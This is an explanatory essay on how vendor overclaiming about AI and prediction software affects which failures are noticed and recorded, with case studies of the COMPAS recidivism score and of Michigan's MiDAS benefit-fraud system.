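# How vendor overclaiming shapes which AI failures get noticed

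## What overclaiming is and how a failure gets on record

Overclaiming means saying that a product does more, or does it more reliably, than the evidence supports. Regulators and lawyers call overclaiming about AI software "AI washing", after "greenwashing", the practice of making false environmental claims. In April 2025, for example, the FTC, the US agency that polices false advertising, alleged that Workado had sold a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when it scored 53% in independent testing.

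Three parties usually have a stake in such a claim. The vendor makes or sells the system. The deployer, which might be an employer, a court or a benefits agency, buys it and uses it. The third party is the people it is used on, who rarely see the sales material and live with the mistakes. It is harder than it looks to work out how inflated claims affect the chance that anyone notices those mistakes, records them and pays for them.

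A seller can overclaim in good faith. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) defines AI hype as any claim about performance or capability that lacks empirical or rigorous theoretical support. For Thais, support requires a properly designed and reproducible test, a result that holds outside the original setting, and a precise description of what the test measured. By this standard, a vendor who quotes a genuine score from an unrepresentative test is overclaiming. Thais puts much of the responsibility on researchers and developers, who build systems in controlled laboratory conditions and then release them into less controlled ones without enough further testing.

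### What a vendor can overstate

One form of overclaiming is exaggerating what a system can do. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of IBM's Watson, which may well have handled some specific medical tasks but which IBM sold as a solution to the problems of health care in general. The MD Anderson cancer centre cancelled its Watson contract after spending $62 million without getting results.

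Reliability claims are about how often a system does its job correctly. In 2018 Microsoft announced that its software translated Chinese into English as accurately as humans did. Outside researchers soon found that the software did worse than humans when they judged whole documents or compared it with expert translators. Microsoft had based its claim on a test that happened to favor the software.

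The remaining form of overclaiming concerns whether a product uses AI at all. ScaleFactor, a start-up, told small businesses that its AI could replace their accountants. According to former employees, dozens of accountants in Texas and the Philippines did most of the work by hand, and some customers got back books full of errors. Elsayed (2026), in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, calls these fictitious AI claims and includes old rule-based office workflows that firms relabel as "AI-powered". The law firm Cooley, in its reading of the FTC's 2023 guidance, identified a subtler version, in which a company says its product has AI in it when the company only used an AI tool during development.

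Firms can also understate their use of AI. *AI-washing* (2025), an experiment with 401 US respondents, counts firms that hide their use of AI as AI washers, along with firms that claim to use AI when they don't. When a firm hides its use of AI, people do not blame the software for failures because they do not know it is there.

In its guidance, the FTC asked advertisers whether they were exaggerating what the product can do, whether they were promising that it beats a non-AI product, whether they knew the risks, and whether the product used AI at all. Fox Rothschild (2023), another law firm, reproduced these questions. None of the three forms covers risks separately, but Elsayed lists concealed limitations as a type of AI washing, and in practice a vendor who leaves out a known weakness implies that the product is more reliable than it is.

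The forms of overclaiming differ in what it takes to expose them. Anyone with the product and many examples with known answers can disprove a false reliability claim. Exposing a false claim that AI is involved tends to require an insider, as at ScaleFactor. A claim about capability can survive for years, because the buyer can always hope that the next version will deliver.

### The question that gets skipped

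Raji and colleagues use cases like these to criticize AI's critics as well as its salespeople, arguing that much of the debate about AI ethics takes for granted that the systems work. They point to a review of ethics guidelines which found that few acknowledged that AI might not work as advertised. Research on fairness often looks for the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy, which assumes the system is accurate to begin with. Rules that entitle people to an explanation of their score, so that they can do better next time, don't help if the score is noise. Criticism can also advertise a product by accepting the vendor's account of how powerful it is, which the historian Lee Vinsel calls "criti-hype". For example, Cambridge Analytica became notorious for supposedly steering voters with personality profiles, but it turned out to assign those profiles barely better than chance.

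It matters to ask first whether a product works, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a working product's benefits outweigh its harms, but a product that does not work has no benefits to weigh. The law is also simpler in that case. Discrimination by an accurate system raises hard legal questions, while a product that fails to do its job looks like any other defective product, which consumer protection and warranty law have long covered.

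The paper calls these breakdowns functionality failures, meaning the system does not do the job the vendor sold it to do, whether or not it is also biased. The paper sorts these failures into four classes.

| Class of failure | What goes wrong | Example from Raji and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | No available data could support the prediction, in principle or in practice | Software that claims to read "criminality" from a face |
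| Engineering failures | The builders choose a bad design, execute it badly or leave out a safeguard | Idaho's formula for Medicaid assistance limits, whose builders threw out two-thirds of their records as faulty |
| Post-deployment failures | The system meets conditions, attackers or users that its builders did not plan for | Las Vegas police, who used unsuitable photos in almost half of one year's face searches |
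| Communication failures | Someone falsifies, overstates or misrepresents what the system can do | ScaleFactor's automated accountant |

Overclaiming belongs in the last row, but the rows overlap. A vendor has to overclaim to sell a system for an impossible task, and according to the paper, communication failures often accompany the other kinds.

The evidence supports the taxonomy better than it supports the paper's opening line, "Deployed AI systems often do not work." The authors started with over 800 cases from a repository compiled by journalism professionals and kept 283, from 2012 to 2021, in which a failure of the technology had caused the reported harm. These cases show what kinds of failure exist but not how often deployed systems fail, because the repository collected controversies and the authors removed every case in which the technology had worked. The cases also predate today's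 language models. The paper's narrower point still holds, that whether a particular product does a particular job is a question to ask before the others. The authors concede that some regulators, such as the US agency that approves medical devices, already ask it.

### How a true number misleads

A vendor can also overclaim without publishing any false figures. Suppose a fraud detector is right 95% of the time on both honest and fraudulent claims, and a benefits agency runs it on 100,000 claims, of which 1% are fraudulent.

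| | Fraudulent claims | Honest claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 4,950 | 5,900 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 94,050 | 94,100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Three terms describe what happened. The base rate is the share of claims that really are fraudulent, here 1%. The false positive rate is the share of honest claims that the detector wrongly flags: 4,950 out of 99,000, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct: 950 out of 5,900, or 16%. So five out of six flagged people have done nothing wrong, and the brochure can still say "95% accurate". (A program that never flagged anybody would be right on 99% of these claims.)

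The general formula is:

precision = (base rate × hit rate) ÷ (base rate × hit rate + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

The hit rate is the share of fraudulent claims that the detector catches. Precision is low mainly because the base rate is low. If the vendor tests the detector on a sample that is half fraud and half honest claims, the formula gives a precision of 95%. The agency that buys the same detector gets 16%, because only 1% of its claims are fraudulent. For even half of its flags to be correct at that base rate, the detector would need a false positive rate just under 1%.

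Medicine has long known that a test's precision, the share of its positive results that are correct, depends on how common the condition is. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care*, a guide for makers of diagnostic tests, gives the example of a test that catches 90% of the sick and clears 80% of the healthy. When half the people tested have the condition, 82% of positive results are correct, but when 5% have it, 19% are. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats the hit rate and false positive rate as stable for practical purposes while precision changes with the base rate, though it notes that the two rates can also differ between populations. Those differences may be the larger worry when software moves from the laboratory to a different population.

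Each of the 4,950 honest claimants who were flagged knows that one flag was wrong but has no way of knowing about the other 4,949. The agency has all the flags but learns that most are wrong only if it investigates them before acting. Nobody sees the 50 frauds that went unflagged.

### Four steps from harm to record

Most of what the public knows about AI failures comes from incident databases, which are public collections of reported events in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes how failures enter these databases as a funnel with six filters: the harm must be detectable; someone must recognise it as an AI failure; a record of it must exist and survive; the record must reach someone who reports it; a database must pick up the report; and the report must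 fit that database's definition of an incident. Combining the third filter with the fourth, and the fifth with the sixth, gives four steps: detection, attribution to AI, disclosure and pickup.

Sociologists of law had a similar idea over forty years ago. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* describes how an injury becomes a legal dispute. A person has to perceive the injury (naming), then hold someone responsible (blaming), then demand something (claiming), and people drop out at each step. Miller and Sarat (1981), in *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes*, gathered surveys in which 80% of Denver households with an appliance problem complained to the seller or maker, compared with 40% of low-income New Yorkers with consumer problems. The surveys defined their terms differently, so the gap is weak evidence, but it suggests that who drops out isn't random.

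The losses multiply. With invented numbers:

| Step | Harms remaining | Share that gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Harms that occur | 1,000 | |
| Someone detects the harm | 500 | 50% |
| Someone attributes it to software | 100 | 20% |
| Someone discloses it | 10 | 10% |
| A database records it | 5 | 50% |

In this example, even the step that removes the most harms lets one in ten through, yet only one in 200 reaches the database. Doubling the rate at any single step, or doubling the number of harms, would double the final count from five to ten, and someone who looks only at the database cannot tell which of these happened. Mengesha and colleagues make the same point about real databases, where a raw count depends on how readily people report, how much they use the systems and how much harm there is per use. Extrapolating mainly from OpenAI's published figures, they estimate that in 2025 chatbots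 encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 4 million conversations with US users. The AI Incident Database, one of the largest collections, had 12 matching entries, a few of which combined many cases.

### Where overclaiming could act

Inflated claims may make failures harder to detect, because people who trust a system check it less. Some experiments suggest this. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people judged whether texts were deceptive with a machine's help. Telling them the machine's accuracy raised their trust in it, even when the stated accuracy was 50%, which is no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question.

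Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether experience corrects people's trust in an AI assistant. Participants discussed reasoning questions with an assistant that the researchers had instructed to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the always-right assistant 67% of the time and the always-wrong one 21%. Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistant still persuaded them 48% of the time. The questions were deliberately hard (students in a pilot got 47% right when choosing between two options), so people could not easily spot the assistant's errors on their own. A caseworker with a fraud score, or a recruiter who never hears how the rejected candidates would have done, is in roughly the same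 position.

An experiment on the AI label complicates this. In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary office mouse, and told them in two of three rounds that AI was assisting it. The students expected to do better with the "AI" mouse, but they did no better and did not rate it as easier to use afterwards. The study is small and could have missed modest effects. Clicking on a target also gives instant feedback, which may be why the higher expectations did not carry over into the ratings. The label raised expectations before anyone used the mouse, which is also the stage at which a buyer signs the contract.

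Overclaiming can help detection too. "Works well" is hard to refute, whereas "98% accurate" is an invitation to test.

When people decide what caused a failure, a reputation for reliability pushes blame onto somebody else. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union ran Amazon's face-recognition service, Rekognition, on its default setting and found that it falsely matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots. Amazon answered that police should set the confidence threshold at 95% or 99%. Raji and colleagues report that Amazon's own marketing had used 80% or 85%, and that the advice to go higher was in manuals that users did not read. Hiding the use of AI has a similar effect, because the harm is never recorded as an AI failure. Claiming to use AI when people do the work has the opposite effect, so a human bookkeeping error at ScaleFactor could be recorded as a software failure.

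A company that has sold a product on its accuracy has a strong incentive not to publish evidence against it. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched incidents to corporate filings and found that companies themselves report fewer than 2% of the matched incidents. When people in Idaho whose assistance had dropped asked how the state had calculated it, the state said this was a trade secret, and it took a class action to obtain the formula. Deployers can be just as invested in a product. Raji and colleagues cite an Indiana governor who, after a $1.4 billion contract, kept an automated welfare system under which denials rose by 54%. However, regulators can sue over false claims, and a lawsuit puts test results that would otherwise have stayed private into public documents.

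Hype most plausibly makes a failure more visible at the pickup step, because databases draw mainly on the news and the failure of a famous product is news. Mengesha and colleagues judge that the harms most likely to get in are sudden, dramatic, clearly caused by AI and in fashionable fields. Their example of a harm unlikely to get in is a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, describes the same pattern, in which slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce an event that anyone could report. If so, hype would mostly draw attention to failures that already make a good story, and do little to expose those of the fraud score or the credit model.

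So overclaiming could plausibly lower the chance that a failure gets recorded at the first three steps and raise it at the last, though there are exceptions at each step. We can't tell from reasoning alone which effect is larger.

### The failures that nobody noticed

Cases can help, but they have a serious limit. They include only failures that somebody noticed, so any failure that a vendor's claims hid completely is missing. A collection of exposed overclaims will therefore make overclaiming seem to lead to exposure, even if it hides ten failures for each one it reveals. Delays before discovery will also look too short, because the failures that take longest to find are the ones still missing from the sample.

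Miller and Sarat saw the same problem in research on legal disputes, which usually started from existing disputes, so they surveyed households about their grievances instead. Surveys can capture a complaint about a faulty car, but they work less well for automated decisions, because a person turned down by software may not know that software was involved. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of reported failures by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by taking actions in software), shows how much the route to publication can shape the data. Across its 336 main records, the type of disclosure accounted for much of the apparent pattern in the failures' outcomes and the agents' autonomy. Its compilers, who declare that their employer sells security products for agents, advise using such records to design tests and warn against reading them as failure rates.

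A case can show how a failure gets on record: who had a reason to look for it, what they needed to prove it, and who stood in the way. Five questions identify these, whether the system is a court's risk score or an AI agent.

1. What did the vendor claim?
2. How did the system perform?
3. Who found the failure, and how long did that take?
4. Which record did it enter, whether a court file, an audit, a regulator's order or an incident database?
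5. Who bore the cost?

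## The COMPAS score for predicting reoffending

COMPAS is software that estimates how likely a defendant or prisoner is to commit another crime. Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, developed it in 1998 and sells it to jails, prisons, probation agencies and pretrial services across the United States. It is one of the most criticized prediction tools in criminal justice, and it is unusually well documented because the maker's manuals and sales papers are public, journalists tested its predictions for thousands of people, and a state supreme court ruled on it.

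### How the score works

An officer interviews the defendant and takes the rest of the information from criminal records. The full questionnaire has 137 questions. Some are about the record, such as how often police have arrested the person. Others are more personal, and *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* (2022) gives the examples of whether the person's parents ever went to jail and how many of the person's friends take illegal drugs. Most of the answers don't enter a risk score but measure "needs", such as stable housing or drug treatment, to help an officer plan supervision.

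COMPAS calculates a risk score by multiplying each input by a weight and adding up the results. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) lists the inputs to the violence score: current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, history of breaking the terms of release, and problems with work and education. Northpointe kept the weights secret.

Age strongly affects the COMPAS score. Northpointe gives the example of a 51-year-old man, first arrested at 33, with five past arrests for assault, weapons and similar offences. He scores 3 out of 10 for risk of violence. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, he would score 8 with the same history of violence. By the same logic, a young unemployed person who was first arrested early and has done badly on supervision can score "high" without ever having been arrested for violence.

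COMPAS scores from 1 to 10 are ranks. Northpointe took a reference group of offenders from prisons, jails and probation (7,381 people in the version the guide describes), sorted them by raw score and cut the list into ten roughly equal parts. A new defendant's score is the number of the part he would fall into, so a 4 means that about 60% of the reference group looks riskier. Scores of 1 to 4 are labeled "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". The rank does not measure the chance that the defendant will reoffend. If the reference group is mostly low-risk, someone can rank near the top and still be unlikely to reoffend.

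### What Northpointe claimed

Northpointe usually reported accuracy as an AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The guide lists 19 AUCs from studies in Michigan, New York and California, ranging from 0.65 to 0.74. Northpointe described them as generally "moderate to strong", but seven were below 0.70, where the company's own band for that label begins.

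Northpointe also changed how it labeled AUC values. In a 2009 study it called an AUC of 0.70 or more "satisfactory" and one from 0.60 to 0.70 "low to moderate". Three years later it put 0.70 at the bottom of "moderate to strong", so anyone who read only the labels would have thought that COMPAS had improved.

Northpointe also overstated how independently its tool had been evaluated. In its *FAQ Document*, it answers the question of whether an independent source had evaluated the tool by citing peer-reviewed journal articles, including one from January 2009. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, in a concurring opinion in the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), described the 2009 article as the work of three people for Northpointe. Peer review has some value, but it does not make a company's study of its own tool an independent evaluation.

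The score had some independent support. New York's criminal justice agency, DCJS, tested it in 2012 and found that it identified high-risk cases well but greatly overestimated rearrest among people who had broken traffic laws. A 2010 study for California's prison system found that the general score reached the conventional standard of 0.70 but the violence score did not.

In its manual, Northpointe advised more caution in using the score than some users showed. The company told officers that risk assessment predicts how groups behave, not individuals, and that they should override scores that did not fit. It also mocked the lazy reading of the bar chart as "Big bars, bad – little bars, good".

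Northpointe's sales material was less careful. In *Connecting the Dots*, a white paper about sentencing, Brennan and Ilarraza (2015) put "length of sentence" at the top of a list of decisions that risk and need assessment should inform. They wrote that high-risk offenders should get more incarceration and that low-risk ones should ideally get shorter sentences or community alternatives. However, most of the paper's background criticizes mass incarceration, and they also told judges to keep their discretion. The Wisconsin court later required officials to warn judges that the company had not developed COMPAS for use at sentencing. equivant's leaflet *Northpointe Suite* (2017) made the untestable claim that it offered "the most scientifically advanced risk and needs assessments".

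The published accuracy figures were roughly right. The company overclaimed mostly in the adjectives it used to describe the tool, its account of who had checked it, and the uses it suggested.

### The Broward County test

In 2016 the news organization ProPublica published the test that made COMPAS famous and described its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Its reporters chose Broward County, Florida, because the county is large, it uses COMPAS to help decide who goes free before trial, and Florida has strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office gave ProPublica the scores of all 18,610 people it had scored in 2013 and 2014. ProPublica kept the 11,757 people scored before trial and matched them to county criminal records by name and date of birth. When the reporters checked 400 matches by hand, just under 4% were wrong.

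ProPublica counted a person as a reoffender if police arrested them for a new crime within two years, the period Northpointe used. It calculated the main error rates from the 7,214 people with enough follow-up. It treated "medium" and "high" scores as predictions of reoffending because, according to Northpointe's guide, supervision agencies take more interest in both than in low scores.

| | All | Black defendants | White defendants |
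|---|---|---|---|
| People | 7,214 | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (arrested again) | 45% | 51% | 39% |
| Precision (share of flagged people arrested again) | 61% | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate | 32% | 45% | 23% |
| Share of reoffenders missed | 37% | 28% | 48% |
| Overall accuracy | 65% | 64% | 67% |

ProPublica wrote that the score "correctly predicted" reoffending 61% of the time. That figure is the precision, the share of people predicted to reoffend who did, but many people have since repeated it as the tool's overall accuracy. The overall accuracy, which counts correct predictions of both kinds, was 65% (4,716 out of 7,214). Predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right 55% of the time.

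The violence score did worse. Only 20% of the people it flagged were arrested for a violent crime within two years, compared with 8% of those it did not flag. The score had some predictive value, but a judge who reads "high risk of violence" probably doesn't picture an 80% chance that the person won't be arrested for a violent crime in that time.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had applied its two-year cutoff to non-reoffenders but not to reoffenders, so the data included too many reoffenders. This inflates the base rate and the precision, so the tool's flags were, if anything, wrong more often than the table suggests. It has little effect on the false positive rates or overall accuracy.

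Among people who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated 45% of the Black defendants medium or high risk, against 23% of the white defendants, and this gap got the attention. Among people who were arrested again, it had rated 48% of the white defendants low risk, against 28% of the Black defendants.

Northpointe replied that ProPublica had used the wrong measure. It argued that the important question for a judge is whether a high score means the same thing for everyone, and that it did, since about six in ten flagged people reoffended among both Black and white defendants. Some critics also objected that "medium" should not count as a prediction of reoffending. When ProPublica counted only "high" scores, the false positive rates fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but the ratio between them grew.

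### Why both sides had their numbers right

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two findings go together. Start with a group in which a share p will reoffend. The tool misses a share FNR of the reoffenders, so the people it flags correctly make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. Call the precision PPV. For every PPV correct flags there are (1 − PPV) wrong ones, so multiplying the correct flags by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the wrong flags. Divide these by the share who do not reoffend, 1 − p, and the result is the false positive rate:

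FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If a tool has the same precision for two groups with different base rates of reoffending, it cannot also have the same false positive rate and the same miss rate for both. For example, a tool with 60% precision that misses 40% of reoffenders in both groups must have a different false positive rate for each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 400 |
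| Correctly flagged | 300 | 240 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 160 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 27% |

Group A has more reoffenders, so the tool flags more people in that group and, at the same precision, also flags more people wrongly. Group A also has fewer people who don't reoffend, so a larger share of them are wrongly flagged. To wrongly flag 40% of non-reoffenders in group B as well, without losing precision, the tool would have to catch 90% of group B's reoffenders and only 60% of group A's, so the unfairness would then be in the share of reoffenders caught.

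The formula guarantees some gap in Broward but does not determine its size. The difference in base rates alone would have made the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders (72%, against 52% of white ones). The base rates measure arrests rather than offenses. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the 51% base rate for Black defendants partly reflects policing, and the equal precision that Northpointe relied on is weaker evidence of fairness than it appears.

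The formula also depends on accuracy, which gets less attention. If precision in the example above rises from 60% to 90% and nothing else changes, the false positive rates drop to about 7% and 4%, and the gap between them shrinks from 13 points to about two. The bias dispute was so bitter partly because the tool was only moderately accurate. There would have been little to dispute if it had nearly always been right when it flagged someone.

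### Could anyone do as well?

In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) compared the accuracy of COMPAS with that of people recruited online. They gave each of 400 participants short descriptions of 50 real Broward defendants and asked whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reports that participants were right 62% of the time on average, and COMPAS was right 65% of the time. Dressel and Farid also built a formula with two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, and it did about as well as COMPAS.

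COMPAS's maker, equivant, objected in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the paper wrongly described the tool as using 137 inputs, when most of those questions measure needs and play no part in the risk score. The correction is fair but does not help equivant much, because whether COMPAS uses six inputs or 137, it performed no better than a prediction based on two inputs that any court clerk could look up.

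equivant also complained that nobody had tested the two-input formula on an outside sample, and here it has more of a point. A formula fitted to Broward defendants has home advantage in Broward over one built for the whole country. Finally, the company argued that the matching accuracy confirmed that COMPAS works. It does suggest that COMPAS picks up the signal in age and criminal record. A buyer might still ask what the rest of the price is for, and the honest answer is probably the needs assessment and the case-management software.

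The comparison with untrained people is less reliable. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, a 2020 follow-up, found nearly the same result when it repeated the original set-up, in which participants learned after each answer whether they had been right. Without that feedback, algorithms did clearly better than people. Judges get little or no such feedback, so the original experiment probably made human judgment look better than it is. This does not affect the result for the two-input formula. Abrahamson had already cited a 2014 study in which a model using four facts (sex, age, age at first arrest and number of arrests) performed just as well as COMPAS.

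### State v. Loomis

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without the owner's consent. Before sentencing, the court received a report on him that included COMPAS bar charts, which rated him a high risk for pretrial, general and violent reoffending.

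The report given to the judge stated that risk scores "are not intended to determine the severity of the sentence". The prosecutor nevertheless argued that the high scores were factors in choosing the right sentence. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had rated him a high risk to the community, and cited the risk assessment along with his record and the seriousness of the crime when ruling out probation. The judge sentenced him to six years of confinement and five years of supervision.

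Loomis argued that using his COMPAS score at sentencing violated his right to a sentence based on accurate information. Northpointe treated the software's weights as a trade secret, so neither he nor the court could check how it had turned his answers into a 1-to-10 score. David Thompson, an expert witness for the defence, testified that the court did not know whether the comparison population came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

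In July 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin unanimously rejected the appeal. It reasoned that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge and could check the 21 questions and answers in it, such as the answer that he had 12 previous arrests. The court said he could also argue that other facts made the score wrong. The trial judge had also said that he would have passed the same sentence without COMPAS.

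The reasoning about the questions is weak, because a defendant can confirm that he has 12 arrests without knowing how much they count or whether that weight is sensible. The secrecy also hindered the court. Because the formula was proprietary, the two sides could not agree on whether sex was an input to the score or only determined the comparison group. Abrahamson wrote that the justices had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS works and that "few answers were available". Northpointe had offered to file a brief about the tool's history and accuracy, but the court had turned it down over her dissent.

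The court did restrict the score. Judges may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and it may not be the determining factor in whether a person can safely stay in the community. They must give independent reasons for the sentence. Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must also warn the judge that:

- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how the tool weighs factors and determines scores.
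- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders and cannot single out a high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the scores disproportionately rate minority offenders as high-risk.
- Nobody has yet validated the tool on a Wisconsin population, and such tools need constant monitoring and updating.
- The tool was meant for corrections officials' decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

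These warnings are sensible, but oddly, none of them includes the score's accuracy. A judge could read all five without learning that, in the best-known outside test, four in ten people with a medium or high score were not arrested again. The court said that it was in no position to evaluate the research.

The warnings also put little burden on Northpointe, since state officials have to write them and state agencies have to pay for the validation. equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* reported the ruling under the headline "Court Affirms the Use of COMPAS in Sentencing", though it quoted the condition about limitations and cautions.

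### What secrecy did and did not prevent

ProPublica tested COMPAS without seeing its formula. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, Northpointe gave reporters the basics of the formula but not the specific calculations. Measuring how often a score is right requires only the scores and what happened afterwards, and ProPublica got both from public offices through a records request. In a state with weaker records laws, the same test might never have happened, whatever the company chose to disclose.

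The secrecy around COMPAS kept outsiders from finding out why scores differed between groups. It also kept defendants from checking whether the software had treated them properly, so they had little way to prove a mistake even though they were best placed to notice one in their own case. ProPublica counted 1,282 people in Broward County with medium or high scores who were not arrested again, but it did not measure how many of them stayed in jail because of a score.

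### Did bias crowd out accuracy?

Raji and colleagues complain that people argue about the ethics of systems without asking whether they work, and this fits COMPAS fairly well. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* credits ProPublica's investigation with helping to propel research on algorithmic fairness. The investigation's summary reported both the racial gap and the violence score's poor performance, but the poor performance did not start a research field.

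Doubts about accuracy were also older, but neither they nor a local study in Broward became a national controversy. Jennifer Skeem and Jennifer Eno Louden told California's prison system in 2007 that there was no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among its inmates. A 2013 review of 19 American risk tools found that most had only one or two validation studies, often by the people who built them, and one of its authors called the tools "moderate at best". Florida State University researchers prepared the Broward study, *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument*, for the sheriff in 2010.

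But accuracy also got attention. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes Dressel and Farid's paper, which was mainly about accuracy, as "high-profile". The AI Incident Database files ProPublica's analysis under an incident titled "COMPAS Algorithm Reportedly Performs Poorly in Crime Recidivism Prediction", which doesn't mention race. Loomis's lead argument was also about accuracy.

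Specialists knew about COMPAS's modest accuracy for years, but it took a finding about race to bring the tool to a large audience. This conclusion rests on a few examples, not on a count of coverage.

Overclaiming explains only part of the attention COMPAS received. Northpointe's 2009 study put the chance of ranking a pair of defendants correctly at 68%, close to the 64% to 66% that ProPublica found. A slight overstatement of an unremarkable figure is not much of a story, and the company's mild claims may have drawn less criticism than exaggerated ones would have.

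### Use and checking in 2025 and 2026

Courts kept using risk scores despite the controversy. A year after ProPublica's story, Michigan made COMPAS part of its routine with the Michigan Department of Corrections' *Administration and Use of COMPAS in the Presentence Investigation Report* (2017). *Algorithmic fairness*, a 2025 article, describes judges and parole boards as increasingly reliant on risk scores over the past decade in deciding sentence length and early release. The Wisconsin court had tried to restrict similar uses.

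Written standards for checking these tools have improved. The guidelines in CSG Justice Center's *Advancing Fairness and Transparency* (2022) recommend that agencies using such tools after conviction tell everyone involved how the developers built the tool, what it is for and how well it has been validated. They also recommend a written local policy on its use.

Checking risk scores in practice is slow. A2J Lab's *Validation of the PSA in McLean County IL* (2025) tested a different tool, the Public Safety Assessment, which courts use before trial and whose scoring rules are public. It found "moderate evidence" that the scores were valid there. The scores it examined dated from January 2016 to January 2020, so the newest were more than five years old when the report appeared.

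The evidence on COMPAS is older still. The outside tests in New York, California and Broward all used scores from 2014 or earlier, and Dressel and Farid reused the Broward data. A judge in 2026 cannot learn from these studies how well the current version works on the people now coming through the court.

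## Benefit fraud detection in Michigan, California and Amsterdam

Judges still decide the sentence after reading a COMPAS score, but software that looks for benefit fraud can take away people's income before any official has looked at the case. This happened in Michigan from 2013 and in California at the end of 2020. Amsterdam developed a similar tool, tried it on real welfare applications and dropped it. Michigan and California relied on outside companies, while Amsterdam had only its own product to defend, so comparing them gives some idea of how much a seller matters.

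### How MiDAS made its findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency brought in the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, in 2013. Its contractors on the project included FAST Enterprises, SAS and CSG Government Solutions. MiDAS could take a case from suspicion to penalty with no employee involved:

1. It compared the earnings a claimant had reported with the wages employers had reported. Employers reported by the quarter, so the system spread each quarter's pay evenly over its weeks.
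2. If the figures did not match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that the person had stopped checking once the benefits ended.
3. If no answer came within ten days, or the answer did not satisfy the software's rules, it issued a finding of fraud.
4. The agency then demanded the benefits back, with a penalty of up to four times the amount, plus interest.

Spreading pay evenly over a quarter was enough to make an honest claim look fraudulent. Suppose a woman earned $5,200 in the first eight weeks of a quarter, lost her job and claimed benefits for the other five. Her pay averages $400 a week over the 13 weeks, so she appears to have been working while she claimed.

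Fraud also requires intent, and a mismatch in wage records or an unanswered message doesn't show that anybody lied. According to Undark's *Government’s Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020), charging people with fraud without human review violates federal due process requirements.

As late as August 2015, state officials were publicly saying that MiDAS saved money, streamlined the process and rooted out fraud, according to Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015). An agency spokeswoman later told Northern Express, a Michigan newspaper, that the system's purpose was to find fraud so that staff had more time for people who qualified.

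In Michigan, the buyer was overclaiming too. The state may well have believed its own claims, because a system that issues thousands of false fraud findings looks just like one that catches thousands of frauds until somebody checks. It had little financial reason to check, since it collected the penalties. David Blanchard, a lawyer for some of the claimants, told The Guardian that the state was balancing its books at the expense of the poor and jobless.

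### Three years to an error rate

The people MiDAS wrongly flagged for fraud were the first to know it had made mistakes, but each of them knew about only one case. Blanchard told Northern Express about clients whose own families assumed they must have done something wrong. Brian Russell, whose story opens the paper by Raji and colleagues, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

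Lawyers saw many of these cases at once, which made the pattern easier to spot. Kohl, a law professor who worked on such cases with students in a workers' rights clinic, blames a fear of fraud that she says exists in every state's program. By 2015 claimants had brought a class action in state court, and that August Michigan Public reported a growing number of critics. The agency switched off the automatic findings the same month and began requiring employees to make them.

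Michigan took 22 months to stop MiDAS and another 16 to find out how often it had been wrong, which it did only after outsiders pushed for it. The state's auditor general examined MiDAS in 2016, and Sander Levin, a member of Congress from the Detroit area, asked for a review of its fraud findings.

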